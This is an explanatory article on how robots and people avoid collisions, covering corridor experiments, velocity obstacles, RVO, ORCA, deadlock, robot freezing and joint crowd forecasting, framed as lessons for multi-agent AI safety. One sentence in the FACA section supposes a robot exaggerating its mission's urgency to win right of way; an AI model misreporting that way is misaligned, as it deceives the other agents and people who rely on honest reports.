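# Collision avoidance among adaptive agents and its lessons for multi-agent AI safety

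## How moving agents avoid each other and what each assumes about the rest

Collision avoidance among adaptive agents is the problem two people solve when they meet head-on in a corridor. They can pass on either side, as long as both move to their own left or both move to their own right. Each person's best move depends on the other's, and both have to choose at about the same moment. Robots, cars and aircraft face the same problem wherever they share space with one another or with people.

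Multi-agent AI safety studies harm that comes from how several AI systems act on each other and on people, including harm that no test of a single system would reveal. Movement through shared space is a useful test case because the goal is simple (arrive without hitting anyone), the failures are visible, and there are decades of data. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) surveys some thirty years of research just on robots moving among pedestrians.

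### Two people in a corridor

Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, measured how forty volunteers avoided each other in a Bordeaux hospital corridor 7.88 metres long and 1.75 metres wide. People walked it alone, past someone standing in the middle, and towards someone coming the other way. They slowed down mainly when the other person was straight ahead and they had to pick a side; otherwise they kept their speed and steered. They had a slight preference for the right when passing a standing person. The preference was much stronger when both people were walking, so adjusting to each other amplified a weak individual habit.

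*A Mathematical Model for the Behavior of Pedestrians* explains why a shared habit of this kind is useful. Suppose two approaching walkers each pick the right with probability *p* and the left with probability 1 − *p*. Their attempt to pass fails if one picks right and the other left, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and they have to try again. Half of all attempts fail when there is no habit (*p* = 0.5), but only 18 per cent fail when *p* = 0.9. A habit of picking the left, as pedestrians in Japan tend to do, works equally well.

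Honma, Koyama and Kawamura (2015), in *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, had 17 pairs of students walk towards each other in time with a beat. In trials where the experimenters told each person beforehand which way to turn, nobody set off in the wrong direction. When the walkers had to choose for themselves, they started one way and then switched in 57 of 272 cases, counting each person in each trial. One person typically moved about half a second before the other, who then went the same way, but no pair touched.

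Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, let people walk at their own pace and found mutual hesitation in only 8 to 9 per cent of passes. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier experiment's, because Sato and colleagues looked for pairs drifting sideways almost in sync, while the earlier experiment counted individual changes of direction. Hesitation was less likely when the two heads had turned apart in the last 0.3 to 0.4 seconds before anyone swerved. People may well use head movements to predict which way someone will go, a cue that many robots cannot give. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, argue that a pedestrian needs to know which side a robot will pass on and has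 little use for knowing its final destination.

### Agents, policies and planners

An *agent* is anything that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a person, a robot, a vehicle or a software system. A suitcase rolling down a ramp is an obstacle but not an agent, because it does neither. An *adaptive agent*, like each of the walkers in the corridor, changes its behaviour in response to what the other agents do.

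An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into an action. Engineers can write a robot's policy by hand or let the robot learn one by trial and error from rewards. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) surveys the second approach. Nobody has written down a pedestrian's policy, and in the formal model of Goyal and colleagues, every person follows a policy that the robot does not know.

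A *planner* is the part of a robot's software that chooses its path or velocity, and most robots have two. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a global planner searches a map for a route and a local planner turns the next stretch of that route into motion. The local planner does most of the collision avoidance because it responds to newly observed obstacles.

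*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the classic version of what roboticists call the *sense-plan-act* cycle, in which sensors feed a model of the world, a planner makes a plan from the model, and an execution system carries it out. Planning takes time, and if the world changes in the meantime, the plan may no longer fit. Gat mentions a related symptom, "running researcher syndrome", in which someone has to chase the robot to press the emergency stop.

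Modern robots repeat the cycle much faster. The hallway robot of Goyal and colleagues looked three seconds ahead and updated its commands twenty times a second. This speed helps more with changes the robot doesn't cause than with those it does. If the robot moves to one side, the person in front of it may change course in response, and the robot's plan was based on the old course.

### Four assumptions about the other agent

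An agent can observe the others but can control only itself, so it has to fill the gap with a forecast. Mavrogiannis and colleagues make the place of the forecast explicit. In their definition, agent *i* looks for the path *τᵢ* that minimises

*cᵢ*(*τᵢ*) + *λᵢ* *sᵢ*(*τᵢ*, *τ̃*)

where *cᵢ* is the cost of the path itself (its duration, say), *sᵢ* is a social cost such as intrusion into personal space, and *λᵢ* sets the weight of the second against the first. The symbol *τ̃* stands for the predicted paths of everyone else. There is also a hard constraint: the agent's body, moving along *τᵢ*, must never overlap another body moving along *τ̃*. Whatever the planner assumes about other agents enters through *τ̃*, and four assumptions are common.

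The simplest assumption is that the other agent keeps its course, so an agent now at position *p* with velocity *v* will be at *p* + *vt* after time *t*. This is an *independent prediction*, one that leaves out how other agents react to the robot. It takes little computation and is often good enough; even the hallway robot just described used it. But if the other agent changes course, the robot may steer into its new path while avoiding the old one. RHINO and MINERVA, two museum guide robots of the late 1990s, treated visitors as obstacles that do not react, and they served thousands of requests. According to Mavrogiannis and colleagues, however, robots that treat people this way tend to obstruct them.

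A more cautious planner assumes that the other agent may do the worst it physically can. It takes a limit on that agent's motion, such as a top speed, and keeps clear of every position the agent could reach. As long as the limit holds, the planner does not need an accurate forecast of behaviour. But the reachable area grows quickly. The volunteers in Bordeaux liked to walk at about 1.3 metres per second. After two seconds at that speed, someone free to turn in any direction could be anywhere in a circle more than five metres across, and the corridor was 1.75 metres wide. If the other agent is willing to make room, the robot gives up space it could have used and may find no permitted way forward.

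*Reciprocity* is the assumption that the other agent will do its share of the avoiding. In the method of reciprocal velocity obstacles, for example, each of two agents makes half of the needed change in velocity. If one agent does nothing, the other's half is too little and the two remain on a collision course. *NH-TTC* (2019), a paper on anticipatory collision avoidance, points out that an agent that keeps replanning will still arrive at a collision-free motion after a few time steps. The danger therefore lies in encounters that leave no time for those steps. The formal guarantees, however, require every agent to apply the same rule, and Derajić observes that pedestrians and human drivers do not.

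The remaining option is *joint prediction*, in which the planner forecasts the robot's path and the other agents' paths together, so that each affects the others. In the formula, *τ̃* now varies with *τᵢ*. For every path the robot might take, the planner works out how the person would respond. If the person does not respond that way, perhaps because she is looking at her phone, the robot heads for a gap that never opens. Joint prediction also takes a lot of computation. Exact inference of this sort over several steps is NP-hard, and nobody has an efficient general method for NP-hard problems.

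The choice among these assumptions can greatly affect how often a planner succeeds. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) compared planners in simulated crowds whose members did not react to the robot. A planner that the paper labels naive succeeded in 59.52 per cent of runs, and a conservative version of it succeeded in 97.20 per cent. A third planner, which estimates from people's movements whether they are reacting and adjusts its caution to match, succeeded in 95.52 per cent. This estimate is hard to get right. On recorded paths of pedestrians near a moving robot, its balanced accuracy was 73.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

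### How avoidance fails

The most obvious failure is *collision*, contact between two bodies. A collision can be certain well before it happens. A car several metres from a wall may be moving too fast for any braking or steering to prevent a crash. Derajić uses the standard term for such situations, *inevitable collision states*. Because of them, a planner cannot judge danger by distance alone.

*Freezing* is the opposite error, in which the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours even though people would have let it pass. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, describes the freezing robot problem as a continuing challenge despite recent advances.

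*Oscillation* occurs when two agents repeatedly swerve and turn back because each reacts to the other's last move. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, trace it to planners that treat other agents as passive objects. When two robots are on a collision course, each turns far enough to avoid the crash even if the other holds its course. Once both have turned, the direct route to the goal looks free to each, so both turn back onto a collision course. The cycle repeats until they have passed each other.

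Two robots can oscillate like this even when they have picked compatible sides from the start. The *reciprocal dance* is a different failure, in which two agents cannot settle on a side. The students in the walking experiments sometimes did this. It is a nuisance for people, but Johnson (2019), in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, warns that it can be fatal for heavy vehicles, which cannot stop or turn at once. Johnson uses the term more broadly, for any clash of incompatible expectations that sets off one emergency manoeuvre after another. In the demonstration, a simulated driver holds the throttle fully open towards a stationary cyclist while an automatic system brakes, and the car's speed swings up and down as the two work against each other. The braking system relies on a simplified model of the car, and when it makes no allowance for the model's errors, the car hits the cyclist.

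In a *deadlock*, agents block each other and none can proceed under its own rule. If two robots reach a doorway together and both are programmed to give way, both will wait. In freezing, only the robot is stuck, and the people around it can carry on. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) links deadlock to symmetry, since two robots in mirror-image situations make mirror-image choices. Its method measures symmetry by the angle between the robots' relative position and relative velocity. When the angle falls below a threshold, a small change of speed breaks the symmetry. Other designers set priority rules, such as letting the rightmost robot go first or having robots go in order of arrival. *LiveNet* (2024) argues that such rules often work poorly among unpredictable agents, whose cooperation can't be guaranteed.

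### Safety and progress

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes *safety* properties, which require that some bad thing never happens, from *liveness* properties, which require that some good thing eventually does. For a moving robot, the bad thing is a collision and the good thing is arrival, so "progress" is the more natural word for liveness here. A collision violates safety at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can undo it. But a robot that has stood still for ten minutes has not yet violated the requirement that it eventually arrive, because it might still set off. In practice people want arrival within some time limit, which formally turns the requirement into a safety property, since there is now a moment at which the robot is too late.

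Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among the safety properties, with deadlock as the bad thing that must not happen. But roboticists tend to treat it as a liveness property, because they want the robots to get past each other.

Proving that a system is safe does not show that it will make progress. The programming newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a system that does nothing, which satisfies every safety property but never does anything good. But a robot among other agents can be unsafe even when it does nothing. Stopping in a clear spot keeps it safe as long as nothing around it moves, but a moving agent can still run into it. Stopping can also endanger others. A car that halts in a live traffic lane forces the drivers behind it to brake or swerve, and a delivery robot that freezes across a narrow pavement may leave a wheelchair user with no way round except the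 road.

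## Proofs about robots that all follow the same avoidance rule

Some of the strongest results about collision avoidance concern robots that all follow the same rule. If each robot can rely on the others to calculate as it does, whether they collide is a plane geometry problem, and the proofs are only a few lines long.

Two round robots, A and B, each have a radius of 0.5 metres, so their centres must stay at least 1 metre apart. A is at (0, 0) and moves at (1, 0), or one metre per second along the *x*-axis. B is at (10, 0.2) and moves at (−1, 0), almost straight at A. On these courses their centres would pass 0.2 metres apart, so the robots will collide unless at least one of them reacts.

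### The velocity obstacle

Fiorini and Shiller, in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles* (1998), use a drawing to find the velocities A has to rule out. In the drawing, A shrinks to a point and B grows by A's radius, becoming a disc with a radius of 1 metre. Two lines run from A and just touch the disc. If A's velocity relative to B points between these lines, A will hit the disc. Fiorini and Shiller call this wedge of relative velocities the *collision cone*.

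In symbols, let *a* and *b* be the velocities of A and B, *p* the arrow from A's centre to B's, and *r* the sum of the two radii. The collision cone is

*C* = { *w* : |*p* − *tw*| < *r* for some time *t* > 0 }

and the robots are on a collision course exactly when *a* − *b* lies in *C*. Since A can change only its own velocity, it helps to shift the cone by *b*. The result is the *velocity obstacle*,

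VO(*b*) = { *v* : *v* − *b* is in *C* }

which is the same wedge with its tip at *b*. As long as B keeps its present velocity, every velocity inside the wedge leads A into B and every velocity outside it is safe.

In the example, the tip is at (−1, 0) and the wedge is about 11.5 degrees wide. A's velocity lies inside the wedge, slightly nearer to the right-hand edge because B is a little to A's left. The smallest change that gets A out is therefore a turn to the right, by about 0.16 metres per second.

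Fiorini and Shiller also remove the velocities that the robot's motors cannot reach in the next interval. For a single obstacle, the remaining velocities fall into at most three groups, which take the robot in front of the obstacle, behind it, or away from it. With several obstacles, the robot chooses a velocity outside every wedge. In one demonstration, they plan an automated car's path from the fast lane of a motorway to an exit ramp.

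To allow for obstacles that change course, they recalculate the velocity obstacle at regular intervals. This works well when the obstacle is a part on a conveyor belt, but it creates a new problem when the obstacle is another robot running the same method.

### Why both robots swerve back

Suppose A and B both use velocity obstacles. Each changes its velocity by 0.16 metres per second towards its own right, A to *a*′ and B to *b*′. Either swerve alone would have avoided the collision, so the two together are more than they need, and at these velocities their centres would pass 1.8 metres apart.

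At the next step, A checks whether it can return to *a*, its direct course to the goal. Van den Berg and colleagues prove that it always can. B chose *b*′ to be safe if A stayed at *a*, so *a* − *b*′ is outside *C*. This is also the condition for A to be safe at *a* while B moves at *b*′. The same holds for B, so both return to their old velocities and the oscillation begins.

### Splitting the swerve

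Van den Berg and colleagues stop the oscillation by having each robot do half of the work. A no longer jumps to a velocity outside the velocity obstacle but moves to the average of such a velocity and its current one. The velocities that this rules out form the *reciprocal velocity obstacle*,

RVO(*b*, *a*) = { *v* : 2*v* − *a* is in VO(*b*) }

This is the same wedge with its tip moved from *b* to the midpoint (*a* + *b*)/2. In the example, the tip moves to (0, 0), and A leaves the wedge by changing its velocity by only 0.08 metres per second.

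If both robots choose velocities outside each other's RVO and pass on the same side, they do not collide. Because A's new velocity *a*′ is outside the RVO, 2*a*′ − *a* − *b* is outside the cone *C*. For B, the same condition means that *a* + *b* − 2*b*′ is outside *C*. The average of these two expressions is *a*′ − *b*′, the new relative velocity. If both expressions lie to the right of the cone, so does their average, because the average of two points on one side of a straight line is also on that side.

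The proof fails if the robots pick different sides, since the average of a point to the left of the cone and a point to its right can fall inside it. Suppose that in the example A makes half the change needed to pass on the right and B makes half the change needed to pass on the left. Both then drift towards the same side of the corridor and their centres meet almost exactly, which is a worse result than if neither had reacted.

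Two robots automatically agree on a side if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one. When A's smallest change is *d*, B's is −*d*. Substituting *a* + *d* and *b* − *d* into the two expressions above turns both into *a* − *b* + 2*d*, a single point that can be on only one side of the cone. The exception is a perfectly symmetric meeting, where both sides are equally close and the rule doesn't determine which one each robot chooses.

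The same choice also prevents oscillation. When A adds *d* to its velocity and B subtracts *d* from its own, the midpoint (*a* + *b*)/2 does not move, and neither does the tip of the wedge. A's old velocity is therefore still inside the wedge after the swerve, so A has no reason to return to it.

The shares need not be equal. If A takes a share *α* of the change and B takes 1 − *α*, the tip of A's wedge moves to (1 − *α*)*a* + *αb*, and the collision proof still holds with this weighted average. If A is heavy, it might take a quarter of the change, so in the example A changes its velocity by 0.04 metres per second and B by 0.12. But the shares must add up to one. If each robot treats itself as the heavy one and takes a quarter, together they make only half of the necessary change and collide.

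### Agreeing on a side

In a simulation by van den Berg and colleagues, twelve agents swapped places across a circle. Their paths were chaotic with velocity obstacles, but with RVO they were smooth and no agents collided. The same-side result holds for agents that stay as close as possible to their current velocity, whereas the simulated agents stayed close to their *preferred velocity*, which points to the goal. An agent that always followed the first rule would never turn back towards its goal.

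In a 2011 paper from the same group, *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle*, Snape, van den Berg and colleagues concluded that RVO guarantees avoidance for two robots within the current time interval, and only if both pass on the same side. A robot may end up on the wrong side because its goal lies in another direction or because a third robot blocks the nearest way out. This can start a reciprocal dance. Snape and colleagues describe a configuration in which the dance never ends, because each robot's best choice returns both to the velocities they had two steps earlier.

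They fix this by requiring a larger change in velocity to pass on the wrong side. If A's velocity is to the right of the wedge's centre line, A should pass on the right, and by symmetry so should B. The *hybrid reciprocal velocity obstacle* therefore keeps the right edge of the RVO but takes its left edge from the full velocity obstacle. In the example, A still has to change its velocity by 0.08 metres per second to pass on the right, but passing on the left now requires a change of 0.24 instead of 0.12. A robot can still choose the wrong side, for instance to get round a third robot, but it then has to make the whole change itself, as if the other robot would not react.

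Snape and colleagues compared the three methods on five small wheeled robots that swapped places across a circle. The robots oscillated with velocity obstacles and danced at the start with RVO, but did neither with the hybrid method.

These methods don't help much when agents have too little room. In simulations on a circle of fixed size, ten agents using the hybrid method had no collisions, a hundred had 0.18 per time step, and a thousand had 15.14. In a dense crowd, the wedges may cover every velocity an agent can reach, so the agent has to break the avoidance rule. Snape and colleagues drop the farthest neighbour from the calculation and try again. The RVO method of van den Berg and colleagues picks the velocity with the lowest penalty. The penalty is the distance from the preferred velocity plus a term that grows as the time to collision shrinks.

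### ORCA: one line for each neighbour

*Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance* (ORCA), which the same group introduced in 2011, fixes the side in advance by replacing each wedge with a straight line. *AVOCADO* (Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues, 2024) explains this construction before introducing its own method, which estimates how much the other agents cooperate.

Start with a relative velocity *a* − *b* inside the collision cone. Let *u* be the smallest change that brings it to the edge of the cone, and let *n* be the direction that points straight out of the cone at that spot. The two robots together have to supply *u*. If each takes half, their permitted velocities are

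for A: all *v* with (*v* − (*a* + ½*u*)) · *n* ≥ 0

for B: all *v* with (*v* − (*b* − ½*u*)) · *n* ≤ 0

The dot product with *n* measures how much of a velocity is in the direction *n*, so each condition describes a half-plane. A has to change its velocity by at least half of *u* outwards, and B by at least half of *u* the opposite way.

To see that this is safe, subtract the second condition from the first. The new velocities then satisfy

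(*a*′ − *b*′ − (*a* − *b* + *u*)) · *n* ≥ 0

The point *a* − *b* + *u* is on the edge of the cone, and the inequality puts the new relative velocity on or beyond the line that touches the cone there. The cone is convex, so it lies entirely on the other side of this line, and the robots at worst graze each other. The proof needs no extra condition about sides, because both robots calculate the same *u* and *n*.

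A robot has one line for each neighbour. It picks the velocity closest to its preferred one from those on the permitted side of every line. Roboticists call this a linear program because the limits are all straight lines, although the distance being minimised is not linear. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues say it can be solved in milliseconds for thousands of neighbours. The safety proof covers all pairs at once, provided that at least one velocity is on the permitted side of every line. However, a half-plane rules out more velocities than a wedge does, including safe ones that would pass the neighbour on the other side.

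### When the other robot does nothing

With an unlimited time horizon, *u* in the example is about 0.16 metres per second, and each robot changes its velocity by half of that, 0.08. A's new velocity is roughly (0.99, −0.08) and B's is (−0.99, 0.08). Both turn to their own right, and their centres pass the required 1 metre apart.

Now suppose that B holds its course, perhaps because its sensor has failed or because it does not run ORCA. If A keeps the velocity it has just chosen, it makes only half of the change needed to avoid a collision. This increases the distance at which the robots' centres would pass from 0.2 metres to about 0.60 metres. The centres must stay at least 1 metre apart to avoid contact, so the robots touch after about 4.6 seconds.

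But A would normally recalculate many times before then. At the second calculation it finds B still coming and a shortfall of 0.4 metres, and it again makes half of the change still needed. Each further calculation halves the shortfall. With a quarter of a second between calculations, as in the simulations of van den Berg and colleagues, the shortfall is under a millimetre after ten calculations, which take little more than two seconds. A ends up moving sideways at about 0.17 metres per second, slightly more than the 0.16 that would have been enough at the start. In open space, then, a partner that does nothing makes little difference to A. But if B comes round a corner and A has time for only two calculations, A is still about 0.2 metres short.

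Replanning lets A avoid B only because A measures *u* from its current velocity, so each new half adds to the previous ones. If A measured from its preferred velocity, it would start afresh each time, always make half the required change, and still hit B in this encounter. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues do measure from the preferred velocity, but their robot also raises its own share when the other agent fails to cooperate.

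### Which velocity to measure from

The vector *u* depends on the velocities the robots use for *a* and *b*, which need not be their current ones. The choice affects how soon a crowd gets stuck. In practice, planners also ignore collisions beyond some time horizon *τ*, so that a robot does not swerve to avoid a collision that is still a minute away.

One option is to set both robots' velocities to zero in the calculation, as if they were standing still. Stopping is then always permitted, because two stationary robots that are not touching will never collide, so the linear program always has a solution. But the lines now depend only on the robots' positions. If the gap between two robots is *g*, each may approach the other at no more than *g*/(2*τ*). With a gap of 20 centimetres and a horizon of two seconds, that is 5 centimetres per second. A dense crowd therefore moves very slowly and can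 deadlock.

Using the preferred velocity keeps robots moving quickly when there are few of them. However, a robot's preferred speed does not drop as the crowd thickens, so the required changes stay large and soon no velocity satisfies all the lines. Sensors also cannot measure another robot's preferred velocity. If each robot uses its own preferred velocity and the other's observed velocity, the two may calculate different values of *u*, and their halves then do not add up to the full change required.

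The current velocity is a compromise. Both robots can observe it, and it falls as the crowd slows down. But it can fail when robots are densely packed. If the neighbour on A's left requires A to move right at 0.3 metres per second or more, and the neighbour on A's right requires it to move left at 0.3 metres per second or more, no velocity satisfies both. ORCA then chooses the velocity that violates the constraints by the smallest margin, which Martinez-Baselga and colleagues call the "least unsafe" one, and the proof no longer applies.

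How often this happens depends partly on how the robots divide responsibility for avoiding each other. The evidence comes from a related method, in which a *control barrier function* measures the remaining safety margin and the controller must keep that margin from shrinking too fast. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) reports 320 paired simulations. With the usual division of responsibility, roughly half of the control steps had no solution, and 118 of 160 runs violated the safety limits. Choosing the shares to leave the most tightly constrained robot as much room as possible reduced these figures to 6.2 per cent of steps and 24 of 160 runs.

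*Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) addresses a problem with requiring two robots to share avoidance equally. In a mixed group, a less agile robot may be unable to make half of the change in motion, while a more agile one could make more than half. The method therefore assigns more of the change to the robot that can avoid the other with less deviation from its planned motion.

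### Deadlock from symmetry

The symmetry that leaves two robots waiting for each other at a doorway can also make them oscillate, according to *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robots in doorways, corridors and similar bottlenecks.

In ORCA, symmetry can cause deadlock even in open space. With a limited time horizon, the wedge of forbidden velocities has a rounded tip. When two robots meet exactly head-on, their relative velocity enters the wedge through this tip. Braking is then a smaller change in velocity than turning, so both robots brake. They brake again as they get closer, and neither ever turns.

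Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, prove a theorem of this kind for controllers based on control barrier functions. If two robots face each other and each has its goal beyond the other on the same straight line, they always deadlock. The attraction to the goals and the avoidance both act along the line, so nothing pushes a robot sideways. The robots slow down and stop at exactly the safety distance, where the two effects cancel. Making one robot more aggressive does not help, because its extra push also acts along the line. In a laboratory run, three robots deadlocked in this way, and someone had to free them by hand. The theorem does not cover RVO or ORCA, but Grover and colleagues cite simulations in which velocity-obstacle methods also deadlocked in symmetric layouts.

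A common remedy for deadlock is to add noise. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues add a small random error to the neighbour's measured velocity while the neighbour is far away, and reduce it to zero as a collision approaches. Grover and colleagues object that such perturbations have no formal guarantee and that the deadlock may return. They prove that their own controller gets robots out of deadlock and demonstrate it with two and three robots.

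Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, go further and make indecision itself unstable. Each robot keeps to its path and changes only its speed. It stores a number *z*, which is positive when it should speed up and negative when it should slow down, and which changes according to

*τ* d*z*/d*t* = −*ρz* + tanh(*kh*)

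Here *τ* sets how quickly the robot decides. The term *h* is positive if the robot is due to reach the crossing point first and negative if it is due second, and it grows with the urgency of the conflict. The first term on the right pulls *z* back to zero, so the robot ignores mild conflicts. In an urgent conflict, a robot with a tiny lead speeds up while the other slows down. This increases the lead, which increases *h*, and the gain *k* also rises as *z* moves away from zero, so even a tiny lead is enough to settle which robot goes first.

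Sinhmar and colleagues prove that any finite number of robots will settle on an order in finite time, without collision, deadlock or endless readjustment, if their sensing range, gains and motors meet stated conditions. This result is stronger than any available for RVO or ORCA because it covers progress as well as safety. It does not cover direct head-on meetings, in which both robots need the same strip of floor. Changing speed cannot resolve these, so the system has to plan a new path.

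A shared convention may be the simplest solution for such meetings. *Avoiding Deadlocks Is Not Enough* (2024) simulates two aircraft that can deadlock if they prefer opposite turns, but do not if they prefer the same turn. The four-legged robots in *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026) learned such a convention without being programmed to. They kept right when they met on a narrow bridge, although nothing in their training rewarded it. The pedestrians in the Bordeaux corridor had a similar habit.

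### Who should go first

A rule such as "keep right" determines which side robots pass on but doesn't give priority to urgent missions. *FACA* (Singh and Chandra, 2025) lets robots negotiate their priorities in plain language. When two robots predict a conflict, their language models (both GPT-4o mini) exchange messages about the missions until they agree which is more urgent. In one sample dialogue, a robot taking a ventilator to a hospital gives way to one that is closer to the same hospital and carrying an unstable patient.

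Each robot moves according to an *artificial potential field*, in which its goal attracts it and other robots repel it. Singh and Chandra rotate the repulsive force by 90 degrees, so that robots circle round each other like cars at a roundabout instead of stopping when they meet head-on. The lower-priority robot gets the stronger push and makes the larger detour.

An outcome counts as fair here if robots with higher priority reach their goals first. In 100 simulations with priorities that changed along the way, the robots arrived in order of their final priorities every time with negotiation and never without it. Negotiation hardly affected speed in a narrow gap, where four robots took 2.88 seconds with it and 2.95 seconds without it.

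Unlike the ORCA papers, *FACA* contains no proof of safety, and Singh and Chandra leave hard safety limits to future work. They also assume that robots report their missions honestly, so a robot that exaggerated its urgency would get the right of way.

### What the proofs assume

The guarantees for RVO and ORCA require every robot to run the same rule with matching shares of the avoidance. Without this, two robots that both give way can still end up on the same side of the corridor. Each robot must also know which of the moving things around it run the rule. Snape and colleagues use the full velocity obstacle for anything that does not react, but they don't say how a robot would tell which things react.

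The proofs also assume exact measurements of position, velocity and shape. In the head-on example, A turns right because B is 20 centimetres to its left. If A misjudges B's sideways position by more than that, or B's heading by a little over two degrees, it turns left while B turns right. Snape and colleagues tracked their robots with an overhead camera accurate to within a centimetre, smoothed the data, and widened each wedge by one standard deviation of the remaining error. This lowers the risk but does not restore the guarantee, because errors larger than one standard deviation are common.

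Finally, the basic proofs treat a robot as a disc that can switch instantly to any velocity. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles*, give an example in which a robot with limited acceleration picks a safe velocity and turns towards it as fast as it can, but hits a pedestrian before it reaches that velocity. Their method avoids this by choosing among accelerations instead of velocities. Wheels add a further delay. The robots of Snape and colleagues had two driven wheels and could not move sideways, so they spread each change of velocity over three time steps. Until the change was complete, they were not moving at the velocity calculated as safe.

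## Why a robot freezes in a crowd even with perfect predictions

The proofs for RVO and ORCA do not cover pedestrians, so a robot in a crowd has to rely on forecasts of where people will walk. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) argued that a robot could freeze even if it knew exactly where everyone was going to walk. Roboticists had long blamed freezing on the quality of the forecasts, but Trautman and Krause wrote that the forecasts have "little to do with" it. The full argument is in Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013).

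### Forecasts that spread

Many planners forecast a pedestrian's movement with a *Kalman filter*, which estimates the person's position and velocity and the uncertainty of each. New sightings reduce the uncertainty, but a forecast has none to draw on for future steps, so its uncertainty grows with every step. If the estimate of someone's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second, that alone gives their sideways position a standard deviation of 1 metre five seconds ahead. A planner that stays two standard deviations away on either side then has to avoid a strip 4 metres wide for one person, and in a crowd these strips soon cover the whole floor.

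According to Trautman, methods that make a robot's predictions more precise work in sparse crowds but fail above a certain density. Some researchers built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Du Toit and Burdick kept the uncertainty in the predictions fixed at the level of the sensor noise, reasoning that the robot would replan before the error could grow.

### A corridor with no way through

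Imagine five people walking side by side down a corridor 4 metres wide as a robot 0.6 metres wide enters from the other end. Each person is 0.5 metres across and they are evenly spaced, which leaves six gaps of 0.25 metres, counting the two next to the walls. The robot knows exactly where each person will walk, which is straight ahead. It doesn't fit through any gap, so it finds no way forward.

Yet the gaps add up to 1.5 metres, more than twice the robot's width. If the five people spread out so that the robot can pass between two of them, nobody has to move more than 37 centimetres, and everyone still has about 13 centimetres free on either side.

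Trautman's general argument concerns the cost of the robot's best path. Let *x* be the robot's path, *y* the paths of all *n* people, and *z* everything the robot has observed so far. The cost *c*(*x*, *y*) is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. A planner that uses an independent prediction picks the path *x* with the lowest expected cost

*J*(*x*) = ∫ *c*(*x*, *y*) *p*(*y* | *z*) d*y*

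where *p*(*y* | *z*) is the forecast. With perfect knowledge, all the probability sits on the true paths *ȳ*, and the integral reduces to *c*(*x*, *ȳ*). Each extra person takes up floor that the robot could have used and frees none, so the lowest possible cost can only rise or stay the same. Uncertainty does not help, at least on average, because a planner that knows the paths could always copy the choice of one that doesn't.

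The weak point is that *ȳ* does not depend on *x*. If the robot waits outside the corridor, the five people walk straight on, exactly as forecast, but the forecast leaves out what they would have done if the robot had entered. People make room for each other. In overhead video that Trautman analysed, a group walks shoulder to shoulder until someone comes the other way, then spreads out to let that person through.

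This diagnosis is now standard, but practice has lagged behind it. *NavThinker* (2026) notes that many planners still take forecasts as fixed inputs.

### Three ways to model the crowd

The corridor robot used an independent forecast, *p*(*y* | *z*). This forecast settles the people's paths first and the robot has to fit around them, which in effect gives people priority.

A *conditional* forecast, *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*), predicts people's paths for each path the robot might take. Trautman rejects this option because it gives the robot priority. If the forecast is that everyone will give way, the robot can pick any path and rely on the crowd to move, which would make it "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous.

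That objection is too broad, because a conditional forecast doesn't have to predict that everyone will give way. It can predict, for example, that a man reading his phone will walk straight into the robot. *INTERACT* (2026), a paper on automated driving, calls conditioning "the natural remedy" for freezing. Its planner makes one forecast for each thing the car might be trying to do, on the assumption that other drivers respond to the car's intention and hardly at all to its exact path.

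Trautman prefers a *joint* forecast, *p*(*x*, *y* | *z*), which treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and gives neither side priority.

### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman and Krause built their joint forecast from *interacting Gaussian processes* (IGP). A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over whole curves, here smooth walking paths. It has a mean path and a covariance, which describes how far and how smoothly actual paths deviate from the mean. Trautman fitted the covariance to recordings of pedestrians. The calculation treats a destination as one more observation, made at the end of the path.

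The joint forecast is

*p*(*x*, *y* | *z*) = (1/*Z*) *ψ*(*x*, *y*) *p*(*x* | *z*) *p*(*y*₁ | *z*) ⋯ *p*(*yₙ* | *z*)

The factors after *ψ* are separate forecasts for the robot and for each person. The interaction term *ψ* lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two agents come too close, and *Z* rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. For every pair of agents and every time step, *ψ* contains the factor

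1 − *α* exp(−*d*²/(2*h*²))

where *d* is the distance between the two agents at that time. The parameter *h* sets how much distance they keep, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With *α* = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if both are in the same spot, about 0.4 if they are *h* apart, and 0.87 at twice that distance.

The robot looks for the most probable combination of its own path and everyone else's. It takes the first step, observes the crowd again and repeats the calculation. Planning thus becomes a form of inference, in which the robot works out what a member of the crowd with its destination would most probably do, and does that. In the corridor, combinations in which all five people walk straight on and the robot enters anyway get almost no weight, while those in which two people drift apart and the robot passes between them get much more.

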